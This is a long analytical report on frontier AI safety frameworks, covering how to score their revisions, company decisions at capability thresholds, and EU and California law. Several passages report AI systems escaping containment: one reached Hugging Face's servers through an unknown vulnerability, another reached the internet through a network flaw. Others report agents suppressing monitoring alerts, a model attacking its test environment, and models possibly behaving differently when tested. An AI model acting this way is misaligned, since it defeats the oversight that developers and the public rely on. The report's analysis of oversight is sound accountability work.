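It helps to score separately how much a rule demands and whether an outsider could show that the company had broken it. The honesty limit that xAI dropped, for example, would score low on the first and high on the second. A precise number can also be poorly chosen. Kasirzadeh points out that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, and warns that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its own system in a lower risk class.

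Promises to write a standard later are the hardest to score. In 2023, Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of its fourth safety level and set no upper limit on the number of levels, whereas the biosafety levels that inspired them stop at four. Kasirzadeh warns that such a system can turn safety standards into a moving target. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier, promises to write a standard for its most dangerous models and publishes a weak one two years later. The new text is stricter than the old, because a weak standard is stricter than none, but readers who relied on the promise would reasonably be disappointed. The best solution is to mark the original promise as unspecified and score the standard only once it exists, because otherwise a company could gain from leaving its first version blank.

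### Commitments that move to another document

Zhu counts relocated commitments as weakenings. There are only eight, and the overall share of weakenings is still 75% without them, but how they are counted can matter more for individual commitments.

In version 2.2, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, checks on a sample of controls, and periodic tests by leading experts. Anthropic removed this passage in version 3.0. The nearest equivalent is a sentence in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording is less specific, so the text has become looser. But the change may not be a loosening in practice, because Anthropic wrote that framework to comply with the law, which may make the new wording easier to enforce.

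A consistent scale should therefore cover every commitment a company had in force on a given date and note which document contains it. This would also reveal gaps in coverage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and covered harmful manipulation in a companion document in May 2026. An assessor who compared only the 2023 and 2026 documents would miss this thirteen-month gap.

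### Clauses that depend on competitors

A relative-risk clause can change what a framework requires without any edit to the text. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes the reasoning behind such clauses as an extension of marginal risk, which depends on the baseline. It lists possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

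A moving baseline can hide the risk creep described earlier. If each new model adds 8% to the risk from the one before it, the risk roughly doubles after nine models (1.08^9 = 2.0), though no single release looks alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let the total absolute risk from all developers rise unnoticed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

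A comparison of framework versions counts a relative-risk clause only once, when the company adds it. Suppose Alder's framework scores 80 out of 100 until a competitor releases a comparable model without safeguards, which triggers the clause and lowers the score to 50. Neither score alone describes the framework, so an assessor should publish both, with the date the lower one began to apply.

That date may be hard to establish because Google DeepMind, unlike OpenAI, has not promised to acknowledge when it relies on its clause. An assessor would have to log competitors' releases and judge whether their safeguards were comparable, often from little information.

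These clauses also mean that no framework can be fully scored in isolation, because each company's safeguards help set the baseline for the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take account of the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Besides scoring each framework, an assessor could work out the lowest level of protection the frameworks would together permit if every company made full use of its clause. The result would be a worst case, not a forecast, but it would visibly fall if a company loosened its clause.

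### The same text applied to stronger models

A framework can also become more burdensome without its text becoming stricter, because models become more capable. A rule that applies only above a capability threshold imposes no burden on a company until one of its models reaches that threshold. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry required little for the weak models of 2023, but it can require expensive safeguards for a stronger one.

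An unchanged safety commitment may protect the public less as models become more dangerous. Suppose a company promises that its safeguards will stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a new model makes each attempt that gets through ten times as likely to cause serious harm. If the promise stays at 95%, the risk is ten times as high. To keep the risk where it was, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts.

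Kasirzadeh identifies another way a fixed text can fall behind. A policy that tests one model at a time can miss the danger from several models interacting, even if each is below the threshold, and extra tools or computing power can make a model more capable after release. Stringency does not capture any of this, because it measures only what a text requires of a developer. An assessor who wants to know whether the public is better protected needs a separate measure.

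### Loosening and correcting a bad rule

Some rules should be loosened, but if a company never justified the original rule, it is hard to tell whether loosening it corrects a mistake or weakens the company's commitment. If Alder never explained why it defined a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths, nobody can show whether raising the number to 10,000 is an improvement.

An assessor should first record whether a change made the text stricter or looser, regardless of its merits, and then record any evidence that it was a correction. That evidence includes whether the company published a reason, whether it had evidence for that reason before it needed the change, and whether a new rule serves the same purpose. SaferAI considers unexplained changes more troubling when they come close to an important deployment decision. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it activated it, and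 an assessor should note the coincidence even though Anthropic gave reasons. Readers can then decide how much the reasons excuse a loosening.

### A workable procedure

Most of the parts of a better measure already exist, but nobody has put them together. The following procedure would do so:

1. Archive every version of each framework and companion document, with its date and a hash. Zhu's corpus already does nearly all of this.
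2. Fix the criteria before reading the new text, and publish them. If they have to change later, score the old texts again under the new criteria.
3. Have at least two people who did not write the criteria code each pair of passages independently. They should not know which passage is older, so that an expectation of loosening can't influence them.
4. Score scope, obligation and consequence separately. Scope would cover which dangers and models a commitment applies to and what triggers it. Obligation would cover how firm and checkable the promise is, who must act and what the company must disclose.
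5. Give any framework with a relative-risk clause two scores, one with the clause dormant and one with it in use.
6. Compare the first version directly with the latest, as well as each version with the next. Otherwise, a commitment that a company adds in one revision and drops in another counts twice, although the two changes cancel out.
7. Publish the result under several counting rules and sets of weights, and leave out each company in turn. If a verdict changes under a reasonable alternative, report it as undetermined.

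Scoring these aspects separately would avoid having to force a mixed change into one category. Four changes described earlier might look like this:

| Change | Scope | Obligation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta lets high-risk models be deployed with proven safeguards | Same | Stricter | Looser |
| Google DeepMind drops the factor of two from its research threshold | Looser | Same | Same |
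| xAI replaces its honesty limit with a general criterion for risk | Stricter | Looser | Same |
| Microsoft sets a 30-day deadline for publishing material revisions | Same | Stricter | Same |

Zhu considered a simpler measure based only on words like "will" and "may", but rejected it because it would miss changes to scope, actor and consequence, which make up most of the material changes in the corpus.

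Human coding is feasible, since one person spending five minutes on each of Zhu's 710 rows would finish in about 60 hours. A smaller sample might be enough to check the direction of change. In Zhu's test on 50 rows, each of the two other AI models agreed with the final codes on the outcome, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (95% interval 0.82 to 1). Fifty rows are too few to check whether companies announced their changes, since one model's interval on that question ran from 0.30 to 0.82. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many rows. Hiding which passage is older will not always work, because people who know the field will recognise some of the texts.

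Rescoring old texts would also help the indices whose reviewers change. Suppose last year's panel gave a framework 2.0, and this year's panel gives the revised version 2.4. If the new panel also grades the old text and gives it 2.3, only 0.1 of the apparent rise comes from the revision, and the other 0.3 comes from the change of panel. The Future of Life Institute could do this for its framework grades. It would be harder for its other grades, which depend on what companies did during the year. At the least, as Zhu recommends, anyone who scores a framework should state which version they scored, and score it again when the company revises it.

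### What would remain unmeasured

This procedure would measure what companies promise, but a strict promise can depend on a bad test. Kasirzadeh notes that red-teaming depends on the skill and imagination of the testers, who can never try every possible misuse. Two frameworks that both require a week of expert testing would get the same score, even though one company's experts could find a danger that the other's missed.

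A consistent scale also couldn't establish whether a threshold is set at the right level. Coders can see that a trigger of 1.5 is stricter than a trigger of 2, but they would need evidence from outside the text to know whether either would catch a dangerous model in time. They would also need outside evidence to account for rules that a company follows but has not published.

The most serious error it would miss is a false negative, where a developer wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is below the threshold, so the framework's strictest safeguards never apply. Kasirzadeh suggests tying a company's financial obligations to the accuracy of its risk classifications and having outside panels refine the criteria. Both would require knowing how the company tested its models and what it did with the results.

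## What companies did when their own thresholds were reached

When a developer thinks a model has reached one of its capability thresholds, it has to decide what its framework requires and whether to do it, usually before anyone outside the company knows it faces that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced such decisions. At xAI and Google, outsiders raised the question of whether the company had followed its framework by comparing a release with the version in force at the time.

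### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. It had released every earlier model under ASL-2. Anthropic presented the change as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the extra protection. It had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need it, and it released Claude Sonnet 4, which was less capable than Opus 4, under ASL-2.

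The decision was probably less voluntary than it sounds. According to Anthropic's summary, its policy required the higher standard if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic could have kept testing Opus 4 to try to rule out the threshold, but it could not have released the model under ASL-2 in the meantime. A critical post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, cites a *Time* report that evaluators had found the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

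The safeguards had two parts, and outsiders could check one much more fully than the other. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read what users ask and what Claude answers and block a narrow range of material on weapons. Anyone could try to get past these, and Anthropic paid people who succeeded. To protect the weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems holding them. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and did not publish the actual limit in its announcement. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report, describes both parts in more detail, but readers have to take the security part largely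 on trust.

### Releases by xAI and Google

Two months later, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The framework in force was still the February draft, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. Without a model card, nobody outside the company could tell whether xAI had run the tests and withheld the results or had not run them at all.

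The Midas Project's allegation about a later xAI model is easier to assess because it concerns a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a fuller framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied at least half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with models that act as agents, as coding models do. The rule as quoted has no exception for coding models, so this looks like a breach.

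xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only for dishonesty.) That complies with the rule, though only just. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the score by about three points in either direction.

The allegation against Google is less clear. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time called for a new risk assessment after any "material increase in performance", and a score 2.7 times as high seems to qualify.

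Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had also run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

If Google ran the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its commitment, whichever model was involved. It had not published them when the Midas Project asked, so outsiders had only a spokesperson's statement as evidence. The first reply would have been much easier to defend under the narrower rule Google adopted two months later in version 3.1.

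### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI has also acted on thresholds before it was sure that a model had reached them. OpenAI recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had set out extra safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI planned "as though each new model could reach" High. The first model it treated that way was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026.

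The advantage of a precautionary rating is that safeguards can apply before anyone proves that a model is dangerous. But the company must still decide which duties come with the rating, and the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI left one out. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Gallagher writes that OpenAI announced the "associated safeguards" at the start of its safety report, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

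OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company was "confident in our compliance" with safety laws, including California's (Nolan, 2026).

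The text partly supports OpenAI's reading. OpenAI's explanation of the risk describes models that could get around its technical safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, and their reading is the more natural one. OpenAI's reading would also make the rule very hard to trigger, because the rule would then depend on an ability the company cannot reliably measure. Still, the release alone does not prove a breach, because the rule covers internal use, which outsiders can't see.

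### Astra's Critical rating

At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued smaller-scale training. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of the model. Four days later, OpenAI formally rated Astra as Critical and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

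So when the rating came, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending a halt, at least in its own judgement. Whether it should have stopped all work on Astra earlier depends on when the model reached the threshold and when OpenAI had specified its safeguards. If Astra was already at Critical on 7 August, OpenAI complied only if the controls announced that day count as the specification; otherwise, it should have stopped the smaller-scale training as well. Either reading is possible, because the main text of the framework sets no deadline for rating a model once the company suspects it has reached a threshold.

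OpenAI published much of its evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models must exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke into a well-protected browser and operating system.

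The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is harder to judge. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, Sol. At that rate, Astra would comply with 85 out of 1,000 such requests. OpenAI has further layers of protection, such as classifiers and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. If these stopped nine out of ten of those 85 requests, eight or nine would still succeed. That may be acceptable, but the framework gives no figure to compare it with.

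OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a test instead of solving the task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but a model that recognised it was being tested for this behaviour would also have avoided it.

OpenAI may have had reason to give an earlier model the Critical rating. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in the July incident, OpenAI's AI used a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. That might have met the alternative test for Critical, which covers novel attacks on hardened targets. Astra, the first model OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved in the incident, so the company evidently did not think the models involved had crossed the threshold. It could argue that the target was not hardened or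 the attack was not novel enough, but it did not explain its view in the August or September announcement.

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI was therefore willing to risk making the product somewhat worse for ordinary customers.

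On 5 November, OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Because customers use the model to find and exploit flaws, OpenAI can't rely on it refusing such requests, so safety depends heavily on who the customers are. The framework required adequate safeguards and lists "trust-based access" as one type, and OpenAI chose to meet the requirement partly by restricting access. The company planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in the same programme, and outsiders cannot check how carefully it approves them.

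### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

The table compares six decisions to stop or wait with what the company's framework required at the time.

| Decision | What the framework required | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | A review of any safeguards that seem not to be working | Chosen after an incident |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of its new security requirements, 7 August | Extra safeguards for any model forecast to reach Critical | Probably required |
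| OpenAI holds its largest planned training run until 28 August | Extra safeguards for any model forecast to reach Critical | Probably required, though the incident also played a part |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, September | Sufficient safeguards while it develops a Critical model | Arguably required, but prompted by an incident |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | Required if OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient |
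| Anthropic delays its next main training run by at least six weeks, November | Delay only if it clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safety arguments | Apparently chosen, with no incident behind it |

The September stop followed a second containment failure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. By then, OpenAI's most capable models were at or near the Critical level, which requires adequate safeguards during development. The failure was good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, so the framework arguably required OpenAI to stop.

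OpenAI has described its pauses both as obligations and as choices. In one policy post, it wrote that it would slow or stop unsafe development "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework". But according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's essay of 30 November cited the September pause as an example of a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage, made without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Both descriptions can be true, but a pause is evidence that a framework can constrain a company under pressure only if the framework required it. A voluntary pause suggests that the company was willing to stop on that occasion, but it could decide differently the next time.

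The sequence of events suggests that incidents influenced the decisions to pause or stop more than the framework's text did. The framework had contained the same thresholds since April 2025, but the two-week pause and the September stop both followed a containment failure. Only the 7 August pause clearly followed from a test result.

OpenAI's reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. Its post of 18 November included the model among those the company holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", but did not mention a threshold. A successor to Astra would presumably also be at the Critical level, in which case OpenAI could not release it under the framework until the safeguards were good enough.

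Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company doing more than its framework required. Its rivals were so close behind that it probably lacked the clear lead that would have made a delay compulsory. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any security incident. Outsiders can't confirm that the delay lasted six weeks, because they don't know when the training run would otherwise have started.

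### Whether practice can tighten before the text

OpenAI's post of 18 November describes practices that are stricter in several respects than version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, and tests the training environment for weaknesses by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Version 2 has few such rules, so OpenAI tightened its practices before it tightened the framework's text.

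One of the new measures is a system called Control Room. IT之家 reports that it can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of staff giving the order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own off switch. However, on the timings OpenAI gave in August for raising and checking an alert, a model could keep working for an hour before staff give the order.

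A company can also announce stricter practices before they work reliably. On 18 August, while still putting new network controls in place, OpenAI wrote that it had designed them so that a single compromised workload or service could not reach the internet without authorisation. On 20 September, a model got through the controls because of one faulty setting. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press. These disclosures count in OpenAI's favour, because outsiders would probably not have learned of either problem otherwise.

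OpenAI can easily abandon these practices, like its monitoring rules, while they are outside its framework. "We train without internet access" would be a firm commitment in the framework, but in a blog post it only describes what OpenAI was doing in November 2026. The post is also vague about oversight. OpenAI's decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework makes that group responsible for judging whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient.

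A company's practice can also become looser while its framework's text stays the same, if the company stops doing something the framework never mentioned. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic shows that practice can be stricter than the text for some months, with or without a serious incident, but it is too recent to show how long that lasts.

### What outsiders cannot see

In most of these cases, the company itself judged whether its model had reached a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any strict framework creates this pressure, because the more burdensome the requirements that a threshold triggers, the stronger the staff's incentive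 to doubt that the model has reached it.

The announcements fit this account to some extent. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it already had the safeguards, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on the day it announced that its safeguards were sufficient. Neither company has formally rated a model above a threshold and then reported that it could not protect the model. OpenAI's August warning is a partial exception, because OpenAI admitted that Astra might be at the Critical level while some of the company's work still fell short of the new security requirements.

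The public record probably also makes compliance look better than it is. Suppose ten models cross a threshold, but their developers notice only seven, protect them and announce it. The public would see seven dangerous models, all with safeguards, and would not know that three others had no special protection. The record can also understate compliance, because a developer might hold a model back for months, as its framework requires, and never mention it to avoid helping competitors.

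More outside assessors are now working inside AI companies. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working within the company for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements as a whole give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI had promised.

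These first assessments deal mainly with alignment and monitoring. METR, for example, will examine both in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could show whether some of the practices in the November post work as described. None of the four assessors has the stated task of checking whether OpenAI put a model at the right capability level, and that level determines which of the framework's rules apply.

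A lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records. On the day OpenAI signed the agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July incident, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also argues that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it. Because Bonta's claims centre on security, monitoring and misleading promises, the case may never test whether OpenAI rated its models correctly.

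## Whether the EU AI Act and US state laws changed the frameworks

The European Union and California now require some developers to have a safety framework. Neither sets capability thresholds. Each developer still writes its own rules and must then follow them, so the laws could make frameworks stricter or give companies a reason to promise less.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Independent experts wrote a code of practice to show how developers can meet the Act's duties, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

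Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what a signatory's "state-of-the-art" framework must contain:

- measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier
- an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far
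- trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life
- who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed
- how the company will update the framework

The factor of two in Alder's rule from the earlier example works as a measurable tier, but once a model has reached it, Alder would need to add a higher tier and a forecast of when a model would reach it. METR (2025) outlined a framework that would satisfy the Code. The outline also has headings for resources, risk culture and readiness for serious incidents.

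Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under their own criteria. They must leave a safety margin, for example in case their tests underestimate the model. This rule has no exception for what competitors do. So although Anthropic's own policy no longer promises a pause regardless of its rivals, the company has signed a code under which it may not proceed with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable. Anthropic writes the criteria, but it must justify them in a document that goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. (The Code does have one rule that depends on other developers. A model needs no security measures if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.)

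A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after it releases a model, and sooner if, for instance, a serious incident suggests that the risks are not acceptable. The assessment must record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Every update needs a changelog explaining "how and why" the text changed, and the company must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, so some of the Code's effect could be in text the public doesn't see.

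*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 companies in September 2026 that had signed the whole Code. Six of them are among the twelve developers with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign in July 2025, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainty and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

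### European enforcement to December 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

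In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's anonymous sources, reports that formal investigations could start in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

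It is unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the Commission keeps to that position, it will rarely enforce the Code's rule on continuing development, which is the closest the Code comes to a pause commitment.

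### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, governance, and risks from models used internally.

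The Act sets no minimum standard for most of these subjects. For example, Alder could address outside assessors by promising an independent test of every model, but it could probably also write only that it hires assessors when it sees a need.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the framework | "State-of-the-art", with measurable risk tiers | Describes the developer's approach to ten subjects |
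| When the developer must stop | When it judges the risk unacceptable | Only when its own framework requires it |
| Regular review | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is cause | Once a year |
| Explaining a revision | Changelog, with the full text to the AI Office | Public justification and new text within 30 days |
| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | The framework, with limited redactions |
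| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is stricter than several companies' frameworks in one respect. It lets developers ignore public information when assessing catastrophic risk only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". Alder could not dismiss its model's help with a weapon on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same help. Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, both count existing AI models in their baselines.

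Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the Act. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the July incident centres on other claims, so it may not show whether a court would penalise a developer for breaking its framework.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, as Gallagher notes. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could have influenced the 2025 and 2026 revisions only if companies anticipated it.

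### Company texts that follow the law's wording

The dates below, mostly from Zhu's corpus, show how closely some company documents followed the legal steps.

| Date | Legal step | Company document |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| 10 July 2025 | EU publishes the Code | |
| 22 September 2025 | | Google DeepMind's version 3.0 |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | |
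| 19 December 2025 | | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework |
| 30 December 2025 | | xAI's fourth version |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Microsoft's revision; Anthropic's version 3.0 |
| April 2026 | | Meta's version 2; Google DeepMind's version 3.1 |
| 28 May 2026 | | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| 30 June 2026 | | xAI's fifth version |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | |

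The clearest sign of the law's influence is in the fifth version of xAI's framework, under which the company now applies acceptance criteria "to determine whether each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". The Code has the same sentence, apart from a cross-reference. The fourth version, published two days before SB 53 took effect, had a new title beginning "Frontier Artificial Intelligence", which is close to SB 53's term "frontier AI framework".

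The law explains where xAI's new sentence came from, but not why xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty. The Code requires measurable tiers for the main dangers, so xAI could have adopted the EU's wording and kept its numerical limit.

SB 53 probably explains some of Meta's 57 new commitments. Meta's promises on preparedness reports, outside testers' access, redactions and internal models have close counterparts in the law, but its promise to report signs of obscured reasoning goes further.

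The Code's influence is clearest in how the frameworks treat manipulation. The Code names four dangers that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers the first three but not manipulation as such. Google added a manipulation threshold ten weeks after the EU published the Code. Anthropic added manipulation tiers to its compliance framework in March 2026, and OpenAI added a section on manipulation to its own compliance document in May 2026. Meta, which has not signed the Code, does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. This pattern suggests that the Code influenced the frameworks, though Google may have been working on its threshold long before the Code was published in July 2025.

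On this evidence, the laws set a minimum for some subjects, and companies that had said less added text to meet it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher objects that the framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

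According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic has updated its compliance framework to follow its voluntary policy. It revised the framework's risk tiers on 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. On 24 July it changed the framework's threshold for automated research to match version 3.4 of the policy, which was sixteen days old. The law therefore allows Anthropic to change its policy first and its legal commitments afterwards, including the thresholds, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification.

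The voluntary policy can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a review that its policy requires, it could break the law even though the policy is voluntary. Gallagher therefore slightly overstates the division between a detailed policy with no legal force and a vague one that binds the company.

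OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework nearly five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before EU enforcement began, and left its Preparedness Framework unchanged. In February, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework, and so possibly California's law. A similar accusation would be harder to make if the newer document is now the one that OpenAI is legally required to follow. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this was why it wrote the new document, and the approach of EU enforcement explains the timing at least as well.

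### Lowering a voluntary promise to the legal minimum

Microsoft is the best example of a company reducing a promise to what the law requires. It went from discussing its framework every six months to once a year, and its change log says this was "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft could have kept its old schedule and complied with both.

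The practical effect is small. If a problem can arise at any time, the average wait until the next scheduled discussion rises from three months to six, and the Code requires an earlier assessment when there is good reason. Microsoft's new 30-day deadline for publishing material revisions also matches SB 53's, so the same law apparently led the company to loosen one commitment and tighten another.

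Google DeepMind switched from a yearly update of its framework to a yearly review. This is similar to the requirement in California's SB 53 that developers "review and, as appropriate, update" their frameworks, but Google did not give the law as its reason.

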